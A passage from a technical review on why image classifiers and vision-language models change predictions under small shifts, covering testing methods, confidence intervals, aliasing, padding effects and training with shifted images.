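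Shifting and rotating also pushed some content out of the frame, and black pixels filled the gaps. To check whether lost content caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested a network on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Its accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 28.0% under the worst shift. Separately, they filled the gaps with mirrored image content instead of black pixels. Networks trained with one type of filling did much worse when tested with the other, so a test should use the type of filling expected in actual use.

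Trying every combination is justified because gradient search works badly for shifts and rotations. Gradient search, the usual method for attacks that alter individual pixels, follows the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. It left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 63.1%, while ten random tries lowered it to 47.8%, because the error has many small peaks and gradient search gets stuck on one of them. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) found the same problem with simulated camera rotations on an aircraft, where gradient search did no better than random search.

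Exhaustive search is practical for shifts of whole pixels. Shifts of up to s pixels in each direction give (2s + 1)² versions of an image, including the original, so testing 1,000 images with s = 9 takes 361,000 runs. For rotations or fractional shifts, the tester has to choose a grid of values and should check whether a finer grid changes the result. A finer grid of 7,500 shifts and rotations lowered accuracy only slightly in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019).

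### Tests of transformers and multimodal models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that newer model types are still sensitive to shifts, but the results depend heavily on the method. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested XCiT-Small, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. Its consistency was 91.4% under cyclic shifts of whole pixels and 89.8% under half-pixel shifts. A version designed for whole-pixel cyclic shifts reached 100% on those but 94.0% on half-pixel shifts.

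In a comparison of several transformers by worst-case accuracy, a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels, but did better than XCiT and two other designs with built-in local processing under fractional shifts of up to one pixel. A ranking from one type of shift may therefore not hold for another.

In some tests, shifts have almost no effect. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a cyclic shift lowered DINOv2's score for outlining objects only from 0.762 to 0.760, after the researchers moved the features back into place. This score is an average over a dataset, so it could stay nearly constant even if some outlines changed. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, moved the grid that divides an image into patches and averaged the outputs from four grid positions. This raised a similar score for DINOv2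 from 43.8 to 45.2 out of 100 on one dataset, which suggests that the grid's position affects the output.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested multimodal models that answer written questions about images. It applied horizontal cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels, in steps of four.

| Model | Shifted copies with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
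|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |

The left column is 100% minus consistency, and the right column is 100% minus worst-case robustness. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini come from only 560 images, and newer models have since replaced both. A changed answer is not always a mistake, because some questions are about directions or positions in the image, and a cyclic shift can split an object at the edge.

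Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that stable answers were more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the questions correctly overall, but 88% of those for which its answer stayed the same under every visual change they tried, including rotations and added text. A shift test on unlabelled images can therefore help identify answers worth checking, although a stable answer can still be wrong.

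Larger movements can have much larger effects. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang et al., 2026) tested 17 models from the CLIP family, which match images with descriptions. Each model was shown photographs of a small object on, beside or under a piece of furniture, and had to choose the description that named both. All 17 did worse when the small object was off-centre. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 76.7% for OpenAI's larger CLIP model, and from 89.5% to 33.5% for one version of EVA-02.

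In these photographs, an object under a table may also be darker or partly hidden, so position is not the only difference. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted objects of fixed size at different places on textured backgrounds, and the models they tested still did worse when the object was away from the centre. A model could pass a one-pixel test and still fail this one, so the allowed shifts should cover the full range of positions expected in use.

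### How many images a test needs

Suppose a builder applies one random shift to each of 1,000 images and the label changes for 55 of them, the same rate as for ResNet50 in Shifman and Weiss's test. The observed rate is p = 0.055, but another sample of 1,000 images would give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

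where n is the number of images and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 4.3% to 7.1%. A difference of one percentage point between this network and one tested on other images could easily be due to chance.

Adding shifts per image improves the estimate less than adding images. Eight shifts for each of the 1,000 images give 8,000 results, and treating these as independent would produce an interval of about 5.0% to 6.0%. That is too narrow, because an image whose prediction changes under one shift is more likely to change under others. Calculating one average per image and basing the interval on the variation between those 1,000 averages corrects for this.

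It is best to compare two networks on the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, network A changes its label on 55 and network B on 40, including 10 on which both change. Only A changes on 45 images and only B on 30, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error is √(45 + 30 − 15²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.2 points. Because this interval includes zero, the test does not establish that B is more stable.

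If none of the 1,000 labels changes, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 images without a single label change.

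## Why small shifts change the answer

Four parts of a CNN can make its output depend on an object's position: the subsampling layers, nonlinear steps such as ReLU, the treatment of image borders, and the final layers that turn feature maps into scores. Each produces a different pattern of errors, so a builder can usually tell which ones matter in a particular network. A shift alters the feature maps and then the scores, but the label changes only if another class ends up with the highest score.

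### Subsampling and aliasing

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example in which shifting a signal of eight values changes the values that a single max-pooling layer outputs. The layer takes the maximum of two neighbouring values, then moves two places and repeats. The shift is cyclic, so borders do not affect the result.

| | Original | Shifted by one |
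|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| After max pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

The average doubles although the signal has only moved, so adding global average pooling after this layer would not make the output invariant.

To explain the result, Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first step, which is equivariant, takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair with a stride of 1 and gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The second keeps every other value, which leaves either 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1 depending on where the signal lies. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) describes a convolution with a stride of 2 in the same way, as an ordinary convolution followed by subsampling.

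The sampling theorem specifies when the values a layer keeps are enough to reconstruct the ones it discards. Any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the layer must keep more than two samples per cycle of the highest-frequency wave. With a stride of s, every wave must therefore be longer than 2s pixels, or four pixels when the stride is 2.

The list of maxima breaks this rule. It is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave that repeats every four places, and a faster wave that subtracts 0.25 at the first, third, fifth and seventh places and adds 0.25 at the others. If the layer keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, the faster wave contributes −0.25 to each, and the average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it keeps the others, the average is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. After subsampling, the faster wave is indistinguishable from a change in the overall level. Later layers cannot undo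 this effect, called aliasing, because the layer has discarded the values needed to detect the faster wave.

A shift of two places does no harm in this example, because the layer then keeps the same values in a different order. The strides of successive layers multiply, so a network with five layers of stride 2 has a total subsampling factor of s = 32. Its final maps are guaranteed to move with the image only if the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 32, which is true of one combination in 32² = 1,024. The small digit network described earlier has s = 4, which gives one in 16. Azulay and Weiss report a factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, which gives one in 3,600.

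Aliasing and the fixed sampling grid remain the usual explanation for CNNs' sensitivity to shifts. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026), for example, names them as the two main sources.

### Shiftable features

A classifier does not need exact equivariance. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* applies the same kind of max pooling to the steadily rising signal 0, 1, 2, 3, …. The output is 1, 3, 5, …, but after a one-pixel shift it is 2, 4, 6, …. Shifting a list of odd numbers cannot produce a list of even ones, so the layer is not equivariant. But it has lost no important information, because the midpoints between neighboring values in the first list give the second.

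Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, called this weaker property shiftability. They studied wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail and subsample each band. A band is shiftable if a weighted sum of its kept samples gives the filter's response at any position, including those that subsampling skipped. They showed that this holds if and only if there is no aliasing.

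They also proved that a band is shiftable if and only if, for every possible input, the sum of the band's squared samples stays the same wherever the input moves. When they moved an irregular signal of 64 values through all its cyclic positions, this sum varied widely in one band of a standard wavelet transform, even though the signal's mixture of coarse and fine detail stayed the same.

Azulay and Weiss used shiftability to prove that a network can subsample and still be invariant. Let r(x) be a feature's response at position x before subsampling, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. If the feature is shiftable, there is a fixed function B for filling in the gaps:

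r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The inner sum, K, is the same for every kept position, because the positions are evenly spaced and moving B does not change its total. The left side is the sum of the full response. A shift does not change this sum, so the sum of the kept samples does not change either, and global average pooling depends only on that sum. As with a stride of 1, the proof assumes that nothing crosses the border.

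The proof also shows which features are safe to subsample. Suppose a filter responds only when an object part, such as an eye, lies exactly at its centre, so the response is a single 1 surrounded by zeros. With a stride of 2, the layer records either the 1 or only zeros, depending on the eye's position. If the response is broader, say 1 2 1, the layer records either the 2 or the two 1s, so the sum is 2 either way. Azulay and Weiss extend this result for shiftable features to images in which different parts move by different amounts, as when an animal changes its posture, as long as everything within reach of each response moves together.

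### Testing for the effect of subsampling

Zhang traced the loss of equivariance through VGG13, a network of five convolutional blocks, each followed by max pooling. To keep borders from affecting the result, the test used cyclic shifts of 32 × 32 images and circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite side. For every shift, Zhang compared the feature maps of the shifted image with shifted copies of the original feature maps. The two sets matched perfectly in every layer before the first subsampling step. After that step, they matched only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each later step doubled the required multiple.

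Azulay and Weiss measured how sensitivity to small shifts grows with depth in three networks trained on ImageNet. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a separate classifier on the features at each of several depths, then shifted the crop by one pixel. The label changed less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and more often for those trained on deeper layers. The test doesn't show how much of this increase comes from subsampling, because features from deeper layers have also passed through more nonlinear steps and more padding.

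Azulay and Weiss compared two networks similar to AlexNet, one with subsampling and one without, both trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. Both reached about 80% accuracy. The network without subsampling gave the same output wherever they moved the image on a black background, even though they had shrunk the images to sizes not used in training. Since the networks had similar accuracy, the difference in stability is good evidence that subsampling caused the instability.

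A builder can make a similar comparison without training a second network. Azulay and Weiss show that a subsampling network outputs every s-th value of a larger computation that uses a stride of 1 throughout and spaces the weights of the later filters s pixels apart. The builder can take a trained network that ends in global average pooling, set its strides to 1, spread out the later filters and pooling windows, and widen the padding to match. If whole-pixel shifts still change the output, the borders must be the cause, because the network no longer subsamples and global average pooling ignores position. The modified network needs much more computation and memory, but a few hundred images are enough for a diagnosis.

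Plotting the output against the size of the shift is a check that takes less work. Subsampling makes the output repeat, returning to its original value whenever the shift is a multiple of the total subsampling factor s. The plot should cover at least two full periods, or 64 pixels for a network with s = 32, and the object should stay well inside the frame throughout.

### Nonlinear steps

ReLU can bring back high frequencies after a blur has removed them, so blurring the image once is enough to prevent aliasing only if all of the network's operations are linear. Linear layers cannot create frequencies that their input lacks. ReLU cuts a smooth curve off at zero, which leaves a sharp corner that contains high frequencies. Michaeli and Soudry therefore list nonlinear layers, along with subsampling, as a source of aliasing.

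Azulay and Weiss give the example of a signal containing a single 1. A filter with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blurs the signal, the layer keeps every other value, and a threshold of 5 then acts on the remaining values.

| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| After subsampling | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
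| After ReLU(x − 5) | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

Because of the blur, the two sums are still equal after subsampling. They differ only after thresholding, because only one of the subsampled signals exceeds the threshold. Azulay and Weiss print 0 and 6 for the final sums because they leave values above the threshold unchanged, whereas a standard ReLU with a bias of −5 also subtracts 5. Either way, global pooling gives different results for the same signal in two positions.

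The size of the effect depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, both sums are 8. With a threshold of 3, they are 2 and 3; with 5, they are 0 and 1; and with 7, both are 0. A network learns these thresholds, as biases, during training, so nobody can tell from the architecture alone how sensitive a feature will be.

A better blur does not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with the ideal filter from signal theory, which removes all frequencies above the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. After subsampling, one signal is a single 1, and the other has two central values of about 0.64 with small positive and negative values on either side. Both sum to exactly 1, but a ReLU with a threshold between 0.64 and 1 completely removes the second signal and not the first. The blur filters described in a later section therefore reduce sensitivity to shifts but do not guarantee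 invariance.

Azulay and Weiss point out that if a network has any number of stride-1 layers followed by a single subsampling step, a suitable blur just before that step makes the final features shiftable. The ReLUs act at full resolution, and the blur removes the high frequencies they create. Shiftability can fail when a ReLU acts on maps that the network has already subsampled, which happens in almost every practical CNN.

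To test whether a ReLU is the cause, a developer can move an object in one-pixel steps and record the sum of the feature map before and after each ReLU. If the sum is steady before the ReLU but varies after it, the ReLU is the cause. If the sum varies before the ReLU, the cause is in an earlier layer. The object should stay away from the edges of the frame, since padding can also change the sums.

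A network with a stride of 1 throughout passes all whole-pixel shift tests, but its ReLUs can still respond differently when the scene moves by half a pixel, as the four-pixel camera example showed. If a network is stable under whole-pixel shifts but not half-pixel ones, its nonlinear steps may therefore be causing the instability. The two images compared in any sub-pixel test should have equal blur from interpolation.

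### How borders reveal position

A convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere, but its output can still depend on its position in the frame. Near a border, part of the filter covers padding instead of image, and responses that would fall outside the frame are lost. For example, the filter (0, 0, 1) copies each value one place to the left. With five values surrounded by zeros, the first value is lost and the last becomes zero.

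| | Object at the left edge | Object at the right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| After the filter | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 |

The object is identical in both cases, the stride is 1, and the maximum ignores position. The result still depends on which edge the object is at, because the filter pushes the response to the object at the left edge out of the frame.

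Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a convolutional network can use an object's absolute position to classify an image. They placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right corner and trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter, zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling to tell the two cases apart. It classified every image correctly, although a network invariant to position would have done no better than chance.

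They then measured how far information about position reaches from the border. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each one in opposite corners of a black square, and surrounded the square with a black margin of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18 could still classify which corner a photograph was in with a margin of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image is more than 112 pixels from a border, so this information can reach the whole image. BagNet-33, in which each final value depends on only 33 × 33 pixels of the image, could not classify the corner once the photographs were far from the border.

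The image border affects positions far from it because networks have many layers. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters spreads the border's influence one position further inwards, and after subsampling, one position in a feature map corresponds to several pixels in the image.

Kayhan and van Gemert trained these classifiers to report location, so the experiment shows that location information is available, not that an ordinary object classifier uses it. Another experiment tested whether a classifier would use position when it had another way to solve the task. The images showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the class depended only on which block was on the left. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement, and the other reversed it.

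| Treatment of borders | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, reversed positions |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution pads the image with enough zeros that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, so no responses are lost at the border. The networks with no padding or ordinary zero padding learned the position of the blocks instead of their order, and misclassified nearly every image once the positions changed. They would have scored almost perfectly on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data.

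### Position information in trained networks

Networks trained only to classify objects also retain information about position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small readout on their feature maps. The readout had to produce the same gradient, rising steadily from one side to the other, for every image. It could do this only if the feature maps contained information about each point's position.

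The rank correlation between the readout's output and the correct gradient, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16. A readout applied directly to the image scored 0.01. On completely black images, which contain no clues to position such as sky at the top, ResNet-152 scored 0.99. In VGG16, the score rose from 0.10 for features from the first block to 0.66 for features from the fifth, as one would expect if position information spreads inwards from the borders layer by layer.

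Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.38. Islam and colleagues conclude that padding is the main source of position information, yet in the experiment with coloured blocks, the network without padding relied on position the most. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of position information. Without padding, each value in a feature map depends only on the image content beneath it, so it does not directly indicate its own location. But the filter cannot be centred on pixels at the edge, so some responses to objects there are missing from the map, and the pooled output still depends on the object's position. Simply removing the padding therefore does not stop a classifier from depending on position.

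*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) found that at least 1.5% to 3% of the convolutional filters in deep CNNs respond to padding. That is a small share, and a filter that detects the border does not necessarily affect the predicted label.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested the effect on labels by training ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and shifting the test images diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Changing ResNet-18 from zero padding to full convolution raised its consistency, the share of comparisons in which the label stayed the same, from 86.4% to 88.4%. Blurring before subsampling raised it to 88.3%, and both changes together raised it to 90.0%. Border treatment and the lack of blur therefore contributed about equally to this network's inconsistency. Full convolution gained only about one percentage point for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Even with both changes, ResNet-18 gave different labels in about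 one comparison in ten, so these two causes do not account for most of the failures.

### Blind spots

Borders can also create areas where a network misses objects. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. They fed the network an all-zero image, which should produce uniform feature maps. The first layer's map was uniform, because zero padding around a zero image makes no difference. But that layer's biases made its output nonzero, so the zero padding added at the next layer differed from the values inside it. The second layer's map had a one-pixel border of different values, which grew in later layers into lines that spread towards the middle.

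One of these lines lowered the detector's scores for traffic lights across a horizontal band near the top of the image. A light inside the band scored 7%, far below the level needed for detection. When Alsallakh and colleagues moved the scene up or down so that the light left the band, the score was high again. Switching from zero padding to mirror padding, which fills the border with reflected values from the feature map, made lights in the band detectable even before retraining. After retraining, the detector's average precision was 57.0% instead of 49.6%, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

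These results come from a detector, which scores each position in the feature map separately. A classifier with global average pooling averages over all positions, so a weak band in the map affects its output less. Alsallakh and colleagues also expect ImageNet classification to be less sensitive because most of the objects lie away from the edges. Both effects help less when a classifier has to recognise small objects near the edge of the frame.

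Part of the problem comes from the size of the input. When a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 is applied to an image 224 pixels wide, with one column of padding on each side, its 112 positions cover only 225 of the 226 padded columns, so the padding on the right goes unused. The same happens at the bottom, and again at each later layer of this kind. During training, the filters are therefore applied to zeros at the top and left more often than at the bottom and right, and their weights become lopsided.

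An input 225 pixels wide avoids this problem because 113 filter positions cover all 227 padded columns. ResNet and MobileNet apply padding evenly on all sides when the height and width are each one more than a multiple of 32. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five such networks at 225 × 225, adding a line of constant pixels so that the images gained no new content. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. VGG networks apply padding evenly at 224 × 224 because their pooling layers use 2 × 2 windows without padding.

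To test for border effects, a developer can first give the network a uniform image and look for structure in the feature maps. They can then place one object at a grid of positions on a plain background and map the correct class's score at each position. Subsampling produces a fine pattern that repeats across this map, while border effects produce bands or patches at fixed distances from the edges. If changing the padding method moves or removes a band, the border caused it.

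### Fully connected and pooled final layers

The last cause applies only to networks that flatten their final feature maps into one list for a fully connected layer. VGG-16 has 512 final maps of 7 × 7, so the list has 25,088 values, each with its own weights. Unless training has made the weights for neighbouring positions similar, the scores change when an object moves. This happens even if the image moves by exactly 32 pixels, the total subsampling factor, which moves the final maps by one cell. A network with global average pooling would give the same scores after such a shift, apart from border effects.

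In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured how much the final layers of VGG-16 matter. They trained four versions on 60,000 images from 160 ImageNet classes, then shifted the 10,000 test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. They filled the gaps by tiling copies of the image, which has the same effect as a cyclic shift. The loss in the table is the accuracy on centred images minus the accuracy on shifted ones, averaged over all shifts.

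| Version of VGG-16 | Trainable weights | Mean accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened maps | 5.2 million | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Global averages of the last maps | 82,000 | 0.664 | 0.06 |
| Global averages after every pooling layer | 236,000 | 0.636 | 0.05 |
| Flattened maps and global averages | 5.5 million | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Pooling reduced the average loss from 0.09 to 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the version. The version that combined global averages with flattened maps lost as much as the original, so adding position-free features did not help while the network could still use position-dependent ones. The paper's abstract mentions an accuracy of 66.4% and a loss of 0.05 together, but these come from different versions. The version with the smallest loss was slightly less accurate on average than the original.

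Pooling did not remove the effect of subsampling. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues varied the size of the pooling windows in a network with global average pooling. Accuracy peaked whenever the digits shifted by a multiple of the window size. The VGG-16 version with averages after every pooling layer also showed faint, regular bands of error on these digits.

Pooling did not help with size either. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues resized the test images to between 0.1 and 2 times their original size, all four versions were most accurate at the original size and became less accurate as the images shrank or grew. The two versions with flattened maps were slightly less affected by shrinking. The drop in accuracy fits the earlier example in which a doubled spike no longer matched the filter.

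Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that fully connected layers are the primary source of sensitivity to position. This is plausible for large shifts in VGG16, and it agrees with Biscione and Bowers's finding that VGG16 could recognise objects in new positions only with global average pooling. But it does not explain the effect of one-pixel shifts. In Azulay and Weiss's crop test, the PyTorch versions of VGG16 and ResNet50 changed their labels about equally often, even though ResNet50 already ends in global average pooling. The final layers are the first place to look when a network fails under large shifts, but replacing them will probably not be enough to fix failures under shifts of one or two pixels.

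Shifting an object by exact multiples of the total subsampling factor helps show whether subsampling or the final layers change the scores. The object should be on a plain background, well away from the edges. If the scores change under these shifts, the final layers are the likely cause, since subsampling cannot be. If the scores change only under shifts that are not multiples of the factor, the cause is subsampling or the nonlinear steps that follow it.

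### When position is useful

An object's position can be a legitimate clue to its class. Kayhan and van Gemert note that sofas tend to be at the bottom of photographs and the sky at the top, and argue that a network should use position if it truly distinguishes the classes. Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteeing invariance for every possible pattern may lower accuracy on datasets with a strong photographer's bias. Islam, Kowal and colleagues compared ways of handling borders across several tasks in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) and found that position information can improve or reduce performance.

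Information about position seems to help most in tasks that require an answer for every pixel. When Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG16 to label each pixel with the kind of object it belonged to, the standard overlap score was 23.1% with zero padding and 12.3% without. This comparison probably overstates the value of position, because removing the padding also makes pixels over a large part of the image contribute much less to the output. Alsallakh and colleagues, who demonstrated this effect, attribute the drop in accuracy to it.

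Ignoring position helps a classifier more when training data is scarce. Kayhan and van Gemert compared full convolution with ordinary zero padding in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. With 50 images per class, full convolution raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with large training sets the two performed about equally. A small dataset is more likely to contain accidental links between position and class, and a network that cannot detect position cannot learn them. Full convolution made training about 15% slower.

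The choice also depends on whether position will still predict class when the classifier is in use. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt may always show one kind of part on the left, and a classifier can benefit from that until someone moves the camera or reverses the belt. A builder can measure how much the classifier relies on position with a version of the coloured-block test, by moving objects of each class to positions where the training set mostly shows other classes. If accuracy drops sharply, the classifier relies on the original arrangement, and the stated operating conditions must include it.

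## Training on shifted images

Augmentation is usually the first remedy to try because it changes only the training images, not the network's architecture or its speed in use. Each time an image is used in training, it appears at a new random position with the same label, so a network that depends on position makes more training errors. Training can reduce those errors by giving a fully connected final layer similar weights for neighbouring positions. Azulay and Weiss note that a network could also learn smoother filters, whose outputs contain less of the fine detail that causes aliasing. But training rewards correct answers only on the images it uses, and a network can classify those correctly without becoming stable on all images.

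### Methods and their costs

| Method | Procedure | Extra training cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Cut a window from a random place in a larger image | Almost none | The window may cut off part of the object |
| Padding and shifting | Add a border, then cut out a window of the original size | Almost none | Border replaces part of the picture |
| Larger canvas | Place the whole picture at random on a bigger background | More pixels to process | The surroundings are artificial |
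| Worst of k shifts | Try k random shifts and train on the one with the highest loss | About six times the training time for k = 10 | Slow |
| Disagreement penalty | Penalise different outputs for two copies of an image | Up to about twice the computation per image | The builder must choose the penalty's weight |

Standard ImageNet training takes random crops and resizes each one, so objects change in both size and position. Resizing every image to 256 × 256 and cutting out a random 224 × 224 window varies only the position, moving the content up to 16 pixels from the center in each direction. For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, the usual method is to add a four-pixel border and cut out a random 32 × 32 window. A shift of four pixels both horizontally and vertically replaces 23% of the picture with border. A larger canvas keeps the whole picture, but a 48 × 48 canvas has 2.25 times as many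 pixels.

A single random shift often misses the few positions at which a network fails. If 5% of the allowed shifts cause an error on an image, one random shift has a 5% chance of finding an error, and ten have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one. Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random shifts and rotations of each training image, ran the network on all ten, and updated its weights using only the one with the highest loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Searching a full grid instead could have made training 100 or 1,000 times slower.

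A disagreement penalty, or consistency loss, targets instability directly. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml compare several versions of the loss

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ D(f(x′), f(x)).

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct label, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and x′ is a transformed copy of x. D measures how much the two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D can be the squared distance between the two lists of class scores, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

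D = Σₖ pₖ(x′) ln[pₖ(x′) / pₖ(x)].

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the copy. The classification loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. With λ = 1, the total is 0.42. If both probabilities were 0.6, the penalty would be zero, but the classification loss would rise to 0.51. A network that gives every image the same probabilities would also have zero penalty, so a very large λ can make a network stable but inaccurate.

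The copy x′ can be a random one or the worst one found by a search. Yang and colleagues tested a penalty on CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. It reduced worst-case error by about 20% in relative terms, for example from 30% to 24%, with no more computation than earlier augmentation methods. A penalty on random copies roughly matched training on worst-case copies and needed much less computation, so it is a sensible version to try first.

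Yang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the most robust classifier is also the most accurate on unaltered images. The proof assumes that the label does not depend on which transformed version of an image one sees. This assumption fails when position is a clue to the class, as on the conveyor belt described earlier.

### Effect on consistency and worst-case accuracy

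Zhang trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with and without shifted images. Consistency here compares the labels of two random cyclic shifts of each image.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, shifted | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Unshifted | 91.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| VGG13 | Shifted | 93.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| DenseNet | Unshifted | 93.0% | 92.3% | 94.8% |
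| DenseNet | Shifted | 94.4% | 94.4% | 97.7% |

Training on shifted images reduced the number of image pairs that VGG13 labeled inconsistently by about 70%, and the number for DenseNet by more than half. It made both networks more accurate even on unshifted images. VGG13 still gave the two images different labels in 3.4% of pairs, although it had trained on the same kind of shift.

Worst-case results improve less. In the ImageNet test with 775 combinations of shift and rotation, a standard network classified 31% of images correctly under every combination, and one trained with random shifts and rotations reached only 34%. Engstrom and colleagues also tried training on the worst of ten shifted and rotated copies of each image and taking a majority vote over several copies at inference, both separately and together. Their best model reached 56%. Because rotation caused most of the original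 drop, these figures do not measure how much worst-of-ten training would help against shifts alone.

### Does the stability carry over to other images?

Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images that they had shrunk and moved around a black background, and another on images that they had enlarged and cropped. Each network became more stable mainly under the kind of transformation it was trained on, and they saw no evidence that either had learned translation invariance in general. The two kinds of training also differed in object size, so the result shows that stability learned at one size may not hold at another. Stability could still carry over to new objects of a familiar size.

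In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on cyclically shifted CIFAR-10 images and measured its consistency under cyclic shifts of up to three pixels. Its consistency was 97.8% on ordinary test images, compared with 90.9% for a network trained without shifts. The shift-trained network's consistency fell to 84.9% on test images turned upside down. It also fell steadily as Chaman and Dokmanić erased larger patches of the images, which resembles an object being partly hidden.

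Accuracy on the upside-down images was only 45%, and low-confidence predictions change easily. The consistency of a network that used blurring instead of augmentation also fell, from 98.2% to 89.2%. The comparison on upside-down images did not include a network with neither blurring nor augmentation, so it cannot show how much of augmentation's benefit remained. It does show that consistency measured on familiar images can greatly overstate consistency on unfamiliar ones.

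*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) gives evidence that augmentation teaches something more general. Gunasekar trained on CIFAR images placed in the centre of a 48 × 48 canvas, then measured accuracy at all 289 positions where the whole image fits on the canvas, which covers shifts of up to eight pixels in each direction.

Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 scored 90.9% at the centre and 81.8% at its worst position. Batch normalisation rescales feature values using averages recorded during training, and replacing it with a method that does not need those averages narrowed the range to 88.0–91.5%. When Gunasekar also added horizontal flips and random shifts of up to four pixels, accuracy was between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position. Even one-pixel shifts in training made the CNNs almost equally accurate across the canvas. On the larger images of TinyImageNet, training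 with shifts of up to four pixels was enough for robustness to shifts of up to 16 pixels.

Networks without convolutional layers needed more augmentation than the CNNs. Without it, their accuracy fell by as much as 30 to 50 points at some positions. Training with a mixture of shifts, colour changes, erased patches and blended images made a vision transformer about as accurate and robust as the CNNs on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet its accuracy began to fall under the largest shifts. The same mixture without the shifts raised the transformer's accuracy but did little for its robustness, so other kinds of augmentation are not a substitute for shifts.

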